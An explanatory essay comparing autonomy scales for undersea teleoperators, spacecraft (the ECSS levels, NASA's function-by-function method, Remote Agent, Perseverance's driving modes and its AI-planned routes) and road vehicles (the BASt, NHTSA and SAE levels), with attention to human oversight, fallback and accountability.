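# Why autonomy scales differ between spacecraft, road vehicles, ships and weapons, and what a scale for AI agents needs

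## What an autonomy scale measures, and the scale the others descend from

An autonomy scale is an ordered set of levels, degrees or grades for how far a machine acts without people. Engineers and regulators have written such scales for spacecraft, cars, ships and military vehicles, and in the last few years for AI agents, which are programs that use a language model and tools to pursue a goal over many steps. Most of the scales run from a person doing the work at the lowest level to a machine doing it at the highest. The levels in between differ, so a change that raises a machine's level on one scale can leave its level on another unchanged.

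Road and ship scales treat remote steering differently. The road standard SAE J3016, which defines levels 0 to 5 for cars, grades only what the vehicle's own driving system does, so a car that someone drives over a radio link from an office is no more automated than one with its driver behind the wheel. In 2018 the International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, sorted ships into four degrees of autonomy. A ship with some automated processes and a crew aboard was at degree one, but the same ship was at degree three if a person steered it from shore with nobody aboard.

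Engineers call both arrangements remote operation, meaning that a person performs the task from somewhere other than the machine. The two scales treat it differently because the road scale grades the machine's share of the work, while the maritime scale also counted where the people were. The machine's share doesn't necessarily shrink as the people's share grows. Kim, Anthis and Sebo (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction*, put the two on separate axes, one for how little a human operator is involved and one for how much the robot pursues a goal. A drone swarm under close human direction combines a lot of human involvement with a lot of goal pursuit by the drones. The ship steered from shore would score low on both axes, but it still reached degree three on the maritime scale.

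Researchers are often no more explicit about this than regulators. Kim and colleagues reviewed 500 papers on human-robot interaction that had some form of the word "autonomy" in the title, abstract or keywords. Of these, 98 defined the term and another 137 implied a definition. In 238, it was only a label, as in "autonomous robot".

### Ten levels for an undersea arm

Most later writers start from a scale developed for undersea machines. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed the remote control of underwater vehicles, especially their sensors and mechanical arms, for jobs such as searching for and recovering objects. A teleoperator is a machine that a person controls from a distance.

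Distance made an undersea vehicle without a cable hard to control. Radio does not carry far through seawater, so the vehicle has to communicate by sound, which travels at about 1,500 metres a second and carries little data. An operator on the surface waits about four seconds for any response from a vehicle three kilometres down. To steer the vehicle's arm by hand, the operator has to move it a little, wait to see what happened, and move it again.

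The remedy was supervisory control, in which a person occasionally sends a subgoal and a computer at the far end runs the fast cycle of sensing and moving that achieves it. Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, described the typical layout as two computers, one beside the person and one beside the task, with limited bandwidth or a time delay between them. The person, now a supervisor, plans, instructs the machine, monitors it, notices when it fails or finishes, intervenes if necessary, and learns from the experience, while the machine performs the task.

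Between full manual work and full delegation there are many possible arrangements, and Sheridan and Verplank listed ten. In the wording that Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo (2024), in *Human control of AI systems*, reproduce, they amount to this:

1. The human does the whole job up to the point of handing it to the computer to carry out.
2. The computer helps by working out what the options are.
3. The computer also suggests one option, which the human is free to ignore.
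4. The computer selects an action, and the human may or may not perform it.
5. The computer selects an action and performs it if the human approves.
6. The computer selects an action and tells the human early enough for the human to stop it.
7. The computer does the whole job and afterwards reports what it did.
8. The computer does the whole job and reports only if the human asks.
9. The computer does the whole job and decides what the human should hear about it.
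10. The computer decides whether to do the job at all, does it if so, and decides whether to tell the human.

The difference between one level and the next changes along the list, although the list reads like a single progression. Up to level 4, the computer takes over more of the choosing. Between levels 5 and 6, the human goes from approving the action to being able to veto it. From level 7 to level 9, the computer does the same work, and the only change is that the human knows less about it. No level describes a purely manual job, since even at level 1 a computer carries out what the human decides.

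Delay isn't on the list either, and the closest thing to it is the requirement at level 6 that the human be told "in plenty of time", with no figure given. A slow, narrow link explains why Sheridan and Verplank wanted something between manual control and full autonomy, but it does not explain the levels they chose, which would fit a factory or an office as well as a seabed. That generality probably helped the idea spread. *High-Level Teleoperation System for Aerial Exploration of Indoor Environments* traces it from underwater work in the late 1970s to air traffic control, manufacturing and driving. The generality also complicates the view that each field's scale simply mirrors the constraint the field worked under, because the constraint that prompted this first scale left almost no mark on it.

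### Four functions, each with its own level

Twenty-two years later, Sheridan helped to split the ladder by function. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, wanted a basis for deciding which functions of a system to automate and how far, because automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. They divided a task into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Each can be automated to a low or a high level, largely independently of the others. Dividing a task's parts between people and machines is called function allocation.

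Suppose oil is leaking from a wellhead with six valves, and an undersea vehicle has to close the right one. On the 1978 list, the vehicle is at level 3 if its computer proposes valve 4 and the operator may ignore the proposal, and at level 5 if it closes valve 4 once the operator agrees. It is at level 6 if it announces that it will close valve 4 and does so unless the operator stops it, and at level 7 if it closes valve 4 and the operator learns about it afterwards.

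Now take two simpler vehicles. A leak-finder scans the wellhead by itself and marks the leak on the operator's screen, but the operator picks the valve and moves the arm. A valve-turner sends back raw video, leaves the operator to find the leak and pick the valve, and then closes that valve unaided. In the model of 2000 they look like this:

| Function | Leak-finder | Valve-turner |
|---|---|---|
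| Gathering information | high | low |
| Analysing it | high | low |
| Deciding | low | low |
| Acting | low | high |

The valve-turner fits level 1 of the old list exactly. The leak-finder fits no level, because its computer neither offers options nor carries out actions, though it may well contain the more sophisticated software.

Under this fuller description, it is not always possible to say which of two machines is more automated. One vehicle clearly outranks another if it is at least as high on all four functions and higher on at least one. The leak-finder is higher on analysis and the valve-turner is higher on action, so ranking them requires deciding how much analysis is worth how much action, and there is no agreed weighting. In mathematical terms, the scale has become a partial order. Rating a machine with a single number requires choosing a weighting, whether or not it is stated.

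### Whether position on a scale matters

An untidy scale could still tell designers something useful about the people who work with the machine. The main evidence that it does is a 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues. It covered 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation on the same task. A higher level within one function counted as more automation, and so did extending automation to a later function, such as from analysis to decision. None of the experiments contained a pair as hard to rank as the leak-finder and the valve-turner, so the researchers could rank the conditions within each one.

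The experiments had measured very different things, so the team converted the results to ranks as well and computed Kendall's tau for each experiment. Tau measures the correlation between two rankings. It is +1 when they agree completely, −1 when one reverses the other, and 0 when they have no relation. Averaged over 16 experiments, the tau between degree of automation and routine performance was +0.51, which means that people and machines together tended to perform better with more automation, as long as the automation worked.

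Nine experiments also measured how well people did the task by hand after the automation broke down. The average was −0.34, meaning that more automation went with a worse recovery. Participants' awareness of the situation also fell somewhat as automation rose (−0.29), though the experiments disagreed and two found the opposite.

The loss was sharpest at the boundary between automation that analyses information and automation that selects the action. In the six experiments that crossed it, the tau for routine performance rose to +0.68 and the tau for performance after a breakdown fell to −0.90. Onnasch and colleagues suggest that choosing actions keeps people acquainted with the situation, so they are better prepared when they suddenly have to manage alone. By their own table of results, only two of the six experiments measured recovery, so the direction of the −0.90 is plausible but its size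 is close to a guess.

Bainbridge (1983) had described the underlying problem three decades earlier. Designers automate the normal work and leave the operator responsible for abnormal conditions, so the operator takes over when the task is hardest and after the least practice.

The statistics may not hold outside the laboratory. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, note that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students, and one of those four used military personnel working outside their expertise. More automation improved routine performance in one of the four (with airline pilots), worsened it in one and made no difference in two. Of the four, only the experiment with air traffic controllers tested recovery from a breakdown, and it found no effect. Jamieson and Skraaning also report their own experiment with licensed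 nuclear operators in a full simulator. Automating more of the operators' procedures changed neither routine performance nor workload, but it improved their awareness of the plant, the opposite of the average result.

The pattern looks solid for short tasks that a student can learn in an afternoon, and Jamieson and Skraaning accept this. The prediction is largely untested on professionals, for whom designers would most like to use it, and four or five experiments with mixed results cannot show that it fails for them.

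### The dispute over usefulness to designers

Their objection was part of a wider argument. In 2018 the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* devoted a special issue to a paper by David Kaber, an engineer who had worked on levels of automation for years, and to replies from colleagues. Kaber reviewed the existing criticisms that some levels should never be used, that levels do not identify who is responsible for outcomes, and that they may not address the right design question (summarised in EE World Online's *researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*). Kaber still wanted to keep the levels. He restated this position in the slides *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions* (2019), and called for descriptive accounts of how people respond to different levels, to use in developing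 more detailed frameworks.

Jamieson and Skraaning thought that more detail would not help. They recalled a 1985 warning by the researcher Harold Price that function allocation methods depended on large amounts of data about human performance, which did not exist and probably never would. They also had evidence from practice. A 2013 report on flight-deck automation, prepared for the US Federal Aviation Administration, found that several airlines had started with strictly defined levels and then dropped them, because pilots select the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features independently, in combinations that cannot be ranked as levels. This was the leak-finder problem occurring in service. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a software architect from Schlumberger asked whether anyone in the audience found the levels useful, and nobody said yes.

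In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) defended the framework he had helped to build, and argued that simpler and more elaborate versions of the trade-off between routine performance and recovery could meet some of Kaber's concerns. John Lee doubted that refining the single question of "who does what" was the way forward. Sheridan, who had co-written the ten levels forty years earlier, did not expect a science of function allocation to grow out of them. EE World Online quotes him as expecting the design of large human-machine systems to remain "a matter mostly of experience, art, and iterative trial and error".

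The critics have the stronger argument about prediction, because a designer who knows a system's level still cannot confidently predict how a trained crew will cope when the system fails. But Kaber could point to the road levels as a scale that an industry had adopted, and industries and regulators mostly want a label to which they can attach duties, permits or marketing claims. A label can serve that purpose even if it is useless for forecasting human error, provided that different people give the same machine the same label and that the label records the facts on which the duties depend. The complaint about responsibility then becomes central, although it was only one of several that the human-factors researchers raised.

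### Six questions for any scale

The undersea list, the four functions and the evidence about breakdowns point to six things that an autonomy scale may record or leave out.

1. What does the scale grade: a whole machine, one of its functions, or the presence of a crew? Kugele, Petrovska and Gerostathopoulos, in *Towards a Taxonomy of Autonomous Systems*, argue that autonomy belongs to single functions. A car may drive itself while its passengers choose the radio station, and "autonomous car" describes only the driving.

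2. What rises from rung to rung? On the 1978 list it is choice, then consent, then information. Kugele and colleagues try a single quantity instead, the share of time steps in which the user gives no input: α = n/t, where n is the number of steps without input and t the number of steps in all. With steps of one minute, a machine that needs input every second minute has α = 0.5. One that needs it once in a million minutes, or about every 1.9 years, has α = 0.999999. Without α both would carry the same label, "intermittent autonomous". The measure has a weakness that they acknowledge, which is that inputs differ in content: a nudge of a joystick counts for as much as a new destination.

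3. Where is the human, and doing what? A ship under remote operation and a ship that steers itself while someone ashore supervises both have an empty bridge. The person ashore has a very different job in each case.

4. How soon can the human act? Takeover time is the time a person needs to notice a problem, understand it and take control, and any delay on the link comes on top of it. A veto at level 6 over a link with a four-second round trip is worth nothing against a fault that does its damage in two.

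5. What is the fallback, meaning what happens, and who acts, when the system fails or leaves its operating limits? Those limits are the conditions for which its designers built it. A person may have to take over, which is the case that the breakdown experiments tested, or the machine may put itself into a safe state, as a car does by stopping. The ten levels of 1978 cover neither. Operating limits also affect how impressive a level is. A robot vacuum cleaner can count as fully autonomous, on the definitions of Kugele and colleagues, in a room where its makers anticipated every type of floor and obstacle, and lose that status next door.

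6. Who answers for the outcome? Tsamados and colleagues distinguish a person who steps in because a system malfunctions from one who makes the decisions that need a morally accountable party, which the system cannot be. A level can blur the two. An operator who approves valve 4 at level 5, on the strength of a murky picture and the computer's recommendation, has formally made the decision. Whether the operator, the vehicle's maker or the company that wrote the procedure answers for the spill depends on facts that "level 5" does not record.

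## Spacecraft: levels set by signal delay and gaps in contact

Mars is about 55 million kilometres from Earth at its nearest and about 401 million at its farthest. A radio signal travels at 299,792 kilometres a second, so it takes about 3 minutes to cover the shorter distance and just over 22 minutes to cover the longer one. Anyone who sends a command to a spacecraft at Mars waits between 6 and 45 minutes to learn what happened.

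The signal delay prevents anyone on Earth from steering a Mars rover by hand. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) gives an average speed of 93 metres an hour for NASA's Perseverance rover when it avoids obstacles by itself. In December 2025 Mars was 362 million kilometres away, according to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, so a signal took about 20 minutes to travel each way. At that speed and distance, a driver on Earth would have seen where the rover was 31 metres earlier, and the rover would have rolled another 31 metres before a command to stop arrived.

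A satellite in low orbit has short signal delays but long gaps in contact. At a height of 500 kilometres, a signal takes less than a hundredth of a second, but the satellite is within range of a ground station for at most 44 of the 360 degrees of its orbit (arccos(6371/6871) ≈ 22° on either side of the station). One orbit lasts about 94.5 minutes, so contact lasts 94.5 × 44/360 ≈ 11.5 minutes if the satellite passes straight overhead, and less on any other pass. The satellite is out of contact for the other 80 minutes or so, unless its operator has more stations or a relay.

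Mars missions face a long gap in contact as well as a long signal delay. About every 26 months, at solar conjunction, Mars passes behind the Sun as seen from Earth, and the Sun disrupts the radio link. Treating both orbits as circles in one plane gives a rough estimate of the gap's length. Earth then gains 0.46° a day on Mars, and near conjunction Mars drifts across the sky relative to the Sun by 0.46 × 1.52/2.52 ≈ 0.28° a day. Here 1.52 is Mars's distance from the Sun and 2.52 its distance from Earth, in units of the Earth–Sun distance. Controllers who stop sending commands while Mars is within 2° of the Sun therefore send none for about 14 days, and those who stop at 3° send none for about 21. IFLScience's *Perseverance Has Completed a Marathon on Mars* reports that the rover stood still for a month around the conjunction of January 2026, though its team may have parked it for longer than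 the disruption required.

A long signal delay requires a spacecraft to handle fast events itself, while a long gap in contact requires it to keep working without new instructions.

### The European levels

The main European autonomy scale for spacecraft is in *Space segment operability* (ECSS-E-ST-70-11C Rev.1, 2025). The European Space Agency, national agencies and industry associations write common standards through the European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS). This standard covers uncrewed spacecraft and defines on-board autonomy as the ability to manage normal operations or contingencies "for a given period of time" without the ground, meaning the control centre, its staff and its antennas.

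There are four levels for carrying out the mission and two for handling data:

| Level | What happens on board |
|---|---|
| E1 | People on the ground control normal operations in real time; the spacecraft can run stored commands for safety |
| E2 | The spacecraft works through a schedule that the ground planned and loaded in advance |
| E3 | The spacecraft adapts, starting stored procedures when particular events occur |
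| E4 | The spacecraft re-plans its own work to reach a goal |
| D1 | The spacecraft stores essential operating data after a failure or a loss of the ground |
| D2 | The spacecraft stores all mission data, including the science |

From E1 to E4, people give their instructions earlier and in less detail. At E2, they still choose every command in advance. At E3, they write the procedures, but events determine when each one runs. At E4, they supply the goal and the software works out the steps. The D levels depend mostly on memory, so a simple spacecraft that follows a fixed schedule could be at E2 and D2.

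No level mentions a length of time. ECSS puts the times in separate requirements, and each mission fills in its own figures:

- the days for which the spacecraft must continue normal operations without contact;
- the days for which it must survive in safe mode, a state that protects the spacecraft and keeps a permanent link open for repairs;
- the hours that the ground may take to react, with one figure for routine phases and another for critical ones.

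For deep-space missions, ECSS recommends a survival period of at least the longest conjunction plus 10 days. That comes to 24 days for the 14-day gap calculated above, 31 for a 21-day gap and about 40 for a full month. ECSS gives the same sum as the typical period for normal operations. The extra ten days are presumably for repairs, since the previous edition included time for diagnosis and full recovery in its equivalent period. If a fault put a spacecraft into safe mode just before a 21-day conjunction, people would have ten days afterwards to find the cause and fix it.

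The required period rules out E1 for such a mission, because normal operations at E1 need a controller in contact with the spacecraft, but it doesn't require E3 or E4. A spacecraft at E2 can work through a month without contact if its schedule is long enough, and ECSS requires the schedule to hold enough commands for the whole period. E3 becomes necessary when something may happen that planners could not schedule and that cannot wait for an answer from the ground, such as a rock in front of a wheel. A longer gap in contact therefore requires a longer schedule and more memory to store it, but not necessarily a higher level.

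Gaps in contact, as well as signal delay, affect how much autonomy a spacecraft needs. ECSS gives three examples of constraints that should shape a spacecraft's autonomy: the outage the mission can accept, the expected coverage by ground stations, and the longest time the ground could be unexpectedly unavailable. All three concern gaps rather than delay. Even a low orbiter with no noticeable delay needs a stored schedule for the periods when it is out of contact.

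The most unusual part of the standard is the hours it allows for a human reaction. The 1978 list left the reaction time open, but ECSS requires each mission to choose a figure, and the engineers must then build a spacecraft that can wait that long. This makes takeover time a design requirement rather than a test of how quickly people can respond.

### What stays with the ground

Even at E4, the spacecraft remains under human authority. ECSS requires that the ground be able to switch each autonomous function on and off individually. In normal modes, a function the ground has switched off stays off until the ground switches it on again. Controllers can also change the thresholds that trigger automatic reactions, without rewriting the software, and the spacecraft must report every significant action it took by itself. As a last resort, controllers can block automatic entry into safe mode, but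 a safeguard, such as a pair of separate commands, must protect against accidental use.

Ground controllers also decide when the spacecraft leaves safe mode. It can enter safe mode on its own, and once it starts to do so, only high-priority hardware commands may interrupt it. It stays in safe mode until the ground orders it to resume work, then completes the return without further help. If it cannot reach safe mode, it falls back to a survival mode in which contact may be intermittent, and it keeps trying to reach safe mode unless the ground has disabled those attempts.

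Unlike the upper levels of the 1978 list, the European levels do not tie more autonomy to less reporting, so a spacecraft can plan all its own work and still be required to report fully to its controllers. But controllers can switch functions off only when they have a link to the spacecraft. During a conjunction they can't do this for weeks, so they have to decide beforehand which functions they are willing to leave running.

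### The scale for failures that disappeared

ECSS's *Space segment operability* (2008) had a third scale, for failures. At level F1 the spacecraft detects a fault, reports it, isolates the failed part and puts itself into a safe state. At F2 it also returns to a working configuration and resumes the mission. All three tables of levels in that edition have the same caption, "Mission execution autonomy levels", so the failure scale is easy to miss in the table of contents.

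The 2025 ECSS edition, which replaced the earlier one, has no F levels. Its change log contains references to operating experience and consistency with other standards, but no explanation for removing the levels. The abilities they described remain as detailed requirements. Safe mode must bring the spacecraft to a stable condition from any starting point, and normal operations must continue through the failures that the mission has chosen to handle automatically. The spacecraft also must not switch endlessly between a unit and its spare.

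A likely reason for the change is that one grade for a whole spacecraft was too coarse. Software may replace a faulty sensor with its spare and carry on, which is F2 behaviour, while a fault in the main computer sends the same spacecraft into safe mode, which is F1. The detailed requirements can treat those failures separately, but nobody can now compare two missions' handling of failures by reading a label. The old label also determined whether the 2008 requirements for failure recovery applied, since they covered only F2.

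### NASA's method for crewed vehicles

NASA engineers faced a different problem with crewed spacecraft in Earth orbit, where signal delay is negligible. *Methods for Determining the Level of Autonomy* (Proud, Hart and Mrozinski, 2003) describes a way to choose how autonomous each function of such a vehicle should be. Their test case was the Orbital Space Plane, which NASA was then planning. They complained that earlier researchers treated complete autonomy as the goal and tested machines only once they were built.

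They wanted more automation because some decisions during launch must be made in a fraction of a second, and because NASA wanted to be able to launch the vehicle empty as a rescue craft. Neither reason had much to do with distance. They also explained why people on the ground had made most of the decisions until then. Apollo's computers were slow and short of memory, and the deadline for reaching the Moon left no time to improve them. For the Space Shuttle, cost and the limits of on-board computers led to the same choice.

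The method starts by sorting functions into four types: observe, orient, decide and act. The names come from John Boyd's model of military decision-making, and the types closely match the four functions of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens. Each type has its own eight-level scale, from level 1, where a human does everything, to level 8, where a computer works without showing or asking the human anything.

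The designers then answer 35 questions about each function, mostly on a five-point scale. The first group concerns trust, for example how well a person could understand the function and whether someone must be able to override it. The second group concerns costs and benefits, such as the time available, the danger to the crew and the expected lines of code. A spreadsheet turns each group of answers into a limit, and the lower limit sets the level:

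level = min(trust limit, cost/benefit limit)

If trust is the lower of the two, the team can either accept that level or try to raise it through tests and training. If cost is the lower, it can look for a cheaper design. Proud and colleagues scored 137 functions in this way, including these four:

| Function | Type | Trust limit | Cost/benefit limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching for a reason to abort on the launch pad | observe | 4.00 | 7.38 | 4.00 |
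| Carrying out a launch-pad abort | act | 6.76 | 6.63 | 6.63 |
| Choosing a landing site | decide | 4.09 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| Diagnosing the effect of a degraded system in orbit | orient | 4.71 | 2.88 | 2.88 |

Functions used during ascent tended to score higher than those used in other phases, which the team attributed to the shortage of time. The limit there was how fast people can think, not signal delay.

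The decimals suggest more precision than the method had. The team had not yet calibrated the scoring, so a result of 5 did not necessarily mean level 5 on the scale, and they advised using the results only to compare functions. Of the 30 observing functions, 29 have a trust limit of exactly 4.00, which looks more like an upper limit set by the formula than 29 separate judgments. Proud and colleagues also reported that deciding functions tended to be the least autonomous in each phase. But in their figures for ascent, the six deciding functions average 5.67, while the three observing functions all score 4.00. They warned that the same number can mean different things on different scales, so this comparison is weak evidence for or against the pattern they reported.

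The method also did not distinguish the ground from the vehicle, a division that Proud and colleagues left to a later version. It divided work only between humans and computers, so a computer in Houston and a computer on board could receive the same level. The European scale separates the ground from the spacecraft but does not record whether a person or a program on the ground made the plan.

NASA carried the function-by-function approach into its next crewed programme. Hart discusses it in *Methodology for prototyping increased levels of automation for spacecraft rendezvous functions* for that programme's Crew Exploration Vehicle, which had to be able to dock automatically. Signal delay becomes a stronger reason for autonomy as crews travel farther. Watson, Johnson and Trevino write in *System Engineering of Autonomous Space Vehicles* that human exploration needs fully autonomous systems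 once it reaches 5 light-minutes, or 90 million kilometres, from Earth. They also cite the small number of people and skills aboard a large, complicated vehicle, which would be a problem at any distance.

### Remote Agent and its fault

A spacecraft had already flown at the level ECSS would later call E4. In May 1999, NASA gave a program called Remote Agent control of Deep Space 1, a probe for testing new technology. According to NASA, the probe was then more than 96.5 million kilometres from Earth, so a signal took about 5.4 minutes to travel one way.

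Controllers normally send a spacecraft detailed commands. According to *Remote Agent Experiment Validation*, they could instead give the Remote Agent software a goal, such as photographing certain asteroids over the next week while running the engine 90% of the time, and it would work out the commands. They could also lower its level of autonomy and send immediate commands themselves. The level was thus partly a setting that controllers could change during the flight.

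Remote Agent could respond to a fault in three ways, according to *Computer Program Assumes Spacecraft Command* from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which ran the mission. It first tried a simple remedy, such as switching an unresponsive camera off and on again. If that failed, it looked for a new plan that would still achieve the goals. If the problem was too serious, it stopped trying to fix it and waited for help from Earth.

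The actual fault was in Remote Agent itself. Less than a day into the experiment, the software turned on the probe's ion engine and then failed to turn it off, according to JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives*. SpaceDaily reported that the component that issued commands had stopped while other parts kept running. The probe was safe, so the team let the software continue while they studied the problem. They retrieved diagnostic data and ended the run with a command from the ground on the afternoon of 18 May, with about 70% of the objectives met. The cause was probably a small bug. After a second run that week, *Dr. Marc Rayman's Mission Log* recorded that the tests had met all their planned objectives.

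The experiment showed that software could plan and run a real spacecraft from goals, but it ran for only a few days under close observation, so it is weak evidence of reliability over a mission of years. The fault is more useful evidence for designing a scale. Remote Agent's planned responses depended on Remote Agent working, and the remaining fallback was a group of people who could command the probe separately. "E4" describes how the software planned its work, not whether such a fallback existed. ECSS deals with this elsewhere, by requiring the functions that detect failures to be independent of those that run normal operations.

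### How Perseverance drives

Mars rovers have a much longer track record. By 11 December 2025 the Perseverance team had commanded 42.3 kilometres of driving. The rover had actually travelled somewhat less, probably because its wheels slip, and JPL's *NASA’s HiRISE Captures Perseverance Marking a Milestone on Mars* (2026) dates the rover's completion of a marathon, 42.195 kilometres, to 14 June 2026. Perseverance has since taken the record for distance driven on another world.

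People on Earth choose a series of waypoints and one of four driving modes. In the first and simplest mode, the rover follows the waypoints exactly. In the second, it also checks the terrain and stops if it finds an obstacle. In the third, which the team has not yet used, it avoids only the keep-out zones that people have marked on the map. In the fourth, it finds its own way around obstacles and keep-out zones. The first mode resembles E2 on the European scale and the fourth resembles E3, so the same rover can change levels from one drive to the next.

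Maimone and colleagues report that Perseverance has driven 75% of its distance in the fully avoiding mode, less than 1% in the mode that stops at obstacles, and 23% along a path exactly as sent from Earth. They write that more than 90% of its driving has been autonomous, but they count only the fully avoiding mode as autonomous when they describe the rover's longest one-day drive. By that usage, the figure is 75%.

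That drive, on 19 June 2025, covered 411.7 metres, all but about 9 of them in the avoiding mode. It took about 4 hours and 24 minutes, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Breaks Own Rover-Driving Record* (2025). If the rover had stopped every 10 metres for someone on Earth to approve the next stretch, the 41 stops would have added more than 27 hours, which is longer than a Martian day. This estimate assumes a signal delay of 20 minutes each way and allows no time for decisions or gaps in contact.

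The rover's autonomy has clear operating limits. Its software originally prevented it from driving on slopes steeper than 16 degrees, and for two months in the spring of 2024 it could not drive autonomously because the ground was too steep or too rocky. Engineers later raised the limits, partly through a software update in August 2025. Late in 2024 the rover also crossed 75 metres of ground so featureless that it could not measure its own movement from camera images. Faults stopped it on two drives. For the third, the rover's planners switched off the usual protection and instead required one successful measurement every 20 metres. The ground was firm, and they knew that the rover could free itself even after its wheels had turned for 20 metres without moving it forward. The European standard also requires that people be able to disable a single function, but the planners needed to understand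 the terrain to do so safely.

In February 2026 the rover also took over the task of correcting its position estimate, which it did at the end of a 159-metre drive by comparing its own pictures with a map made from orbit. Errors in that estimate grow as the rover drives, and correcting them on board should let it drive for kilometres on a single plan.

### Routes planned by AI on Earth

Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December 2025 and 246 metres on 10 December along routes planned by Claude, a generative AI model made by Anthropic. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) describes them as the first drives on another world planned by artificial intelligence. Claude used orbital images and slope data to identify hazards such as boulders and sand ripples, and produced the waypoints. Before sending the commands to Mars, engineers ran them through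 a virtual copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables.

JPL says that the AI made the route without input from human route planners, using the same images and data that they use. According to Anthropic, however, JPL's engineers first gave the model data and experience from years of driving, and they made minor changes when they reviewed its plans. One change was at a narrow corridor between sand ripples, where ground-level pictures that the model had not seen showed the ripples more clearly. The model therefore drew most of the route, with some human correction. The engineers expect the method to halve planning time, but two drives are too few to test that estimate.

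These drives did not raise the rover's on-board level. As it had for years, it received waypoints from Earth and used the same navigation software to drive between them. The European scale is based on where a decision is made, and the route was still chosen on the ground. On NASA's 2003 scale, however, the level for deciding is 2 when a human chooses a route with a computer as a tool, and 4 when both assess the options and the computer's answer takes priority, which is roughly what happened in December 2025. Both descriptions are correct, so someone told only that Mars driving has "become more autonomous" cannot tell which is meant.

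A model on Earth shortens the planners' working day but cannot help a rover that has lost contact or meets an obstacle between waypoints. JPL's Matt Wallace has said that such systems should eventually run on rovers and drones. Computing power is a serious constraint, since Perseverance's main processors are slow, radiation-hardened chips. The commercial chip it uses to find its position on the map is more than 20 times faster, but at least 46 bits of that chip's memory have become unreliable, so the rover repeats each calculation and accepts a position only when two answers agree.

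## How the road levels are built

Unlike a Mars rover, a car usually has someone aboard who could take over the driving. The three scales that competed for road vehicles in the early 2010s all grade, in different ways, how much that person still has to do.

### Three scales in four years

The first scale came out of a legal inquiry. The German Federal Highway Research Institute (BASt) had asked a group of engineers and lawyers how automation would fit German traffic and liability law, and the group needed categories before it could assess anything. Gasser, Arzt and colleagues, in *Legal consequences of an increase in vehicle automation*, set out five, in a table dated September 2010:

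- **Driver only:** the driver steers and controls the speed throughout.
- **Assisted:** the system does one of the two, within certain limits.
- **Partial automation:** the system does both, but the driver must watch it permanently.
- **High automation:** the driver may stop watching, but must take over when the system asks, after sufficient warning.
- **Full automation:** the system also asks, but brings the car to a safe stop if the driver doesn't respond.

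The US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), followed in 2013 with Levels 0 to 4 in its *Preliminary Statement of Policy Concerning Automated Vehicles*. The lower levels depend on how many of the main controls the car operates. At Level 1 the car automates single functions that work independently. At Level 2 it automates at least two that work together, so that the driver can take their hands off the wheel and feet off the pedals. At Level 3 the driver can hand over all safety-critical functions in some conditions and gets enough time to take them back comfortably. At Level 4 the car performs the entire trip and nobody has to be available to take control. NHTSA was mostly concerned with crash-avoidance equipment at the time, and its Level 1 included automatic braking and electronic stability control. It had already made stability control compulsory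 on new light vehicles.

SAE International, an engineers' association that writes technical standards, issued J3016 in January 2014. The standard's summary sheet, *Automated Driving*, lists six levels. The main division is between Level 2, where a person watches the road, and Level 3, where the system does.

| What the car does | BASt | NHTSA | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes by itself in an emergency, and nothing else | no clear place | 1 | 0 |
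| Steers and keeps its distance while the driver watches | partial | 2 | 2 |
| Drives itself on a motorway, but needs the driver to take over on request | high | 3 | 3 |
| Does the same, but stops safely if nobody takes over | full | between 3 and 4 | 4 |
| Drives itself anywhere a person could | none | 4 | 5 |

Similar names can mean different things on different scales. SAE calls its Level 4 "high automation", which in the German report means a car that still needs its driver as a fallback. The motorway system that can stop safely by itself does not fit properly on NHTSA's scale, because Level 3 requires an available driver and Level 4 requires the car to complete the trip. NHTSA also put a taxi confined to one district and a car that could go anywhere on the same level.

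SAE's scale probably won partly because it built on a rival scale. By SAE's own account, its committee largely adopted the BASt levels, renamed some and added a sixth. The international association of carmakers then aligned its own version of the German levels with SAE's. NHTSA's *Autonomous Vehicles Policy Update 2016* (2016) still used Level 4 of the agency's 2013 scale. But the US transport department used SAE's six levels in its Federal Automated Vehicles Policy, which made J3016 the de facto global standard, according to Heavy Duty Trucking. Easy access may also have helped. SAE let anyone copy its summary table, and the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, who served on the committee, noted in *SAE Levels of Driving Automation* that the 2016 version was free.

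### The parts of the driving task

SAE now shares the text with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The current edition, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), grades how much of the "dynamic driving task" a machine performs. The task covers steering, accelerating and braking, watching the road and responding to events, planning manoeuvres such as a lane change, and signalling to others. It excludes deciding whether to travel and choosing the destination and route, so a car that made those choices itself would not gain a level.

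The most important part of the driving task is "object and event detection and response", which means noticing and classifying whatever is on the road, preparing a response and carrying it out. Systems at Levels 1 and 2 do some of this, since a car cannot keep its distance from another without detecting it, but there are events they can't recognise or handle, and the driver has to cover those. Watching the road is therefore part of driving, so a Level 2 driver with idle hands and feet is still performing the task. Barbara Wendling, the committee's chair, explained in an interview that General Motors' Super Cruise is at Level 2 for this reason, even though it allows hands-free driving (SAE International, *SAE revises levels of driving automation*, 2021).

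J3016 treats the fallback as a separate ability, which a system that drives well may lack. A person who takes over can carry on driving if the car still works. A system that performs the fallback has to reach a "minimal risk condition", the road standard's name for a safe state. This is a stable stop, on the hard shoulder if possible and in the lane if not. If the driving system has failed, another vehicle function may still stop the car, but J3016 doesn't count that towards the level.

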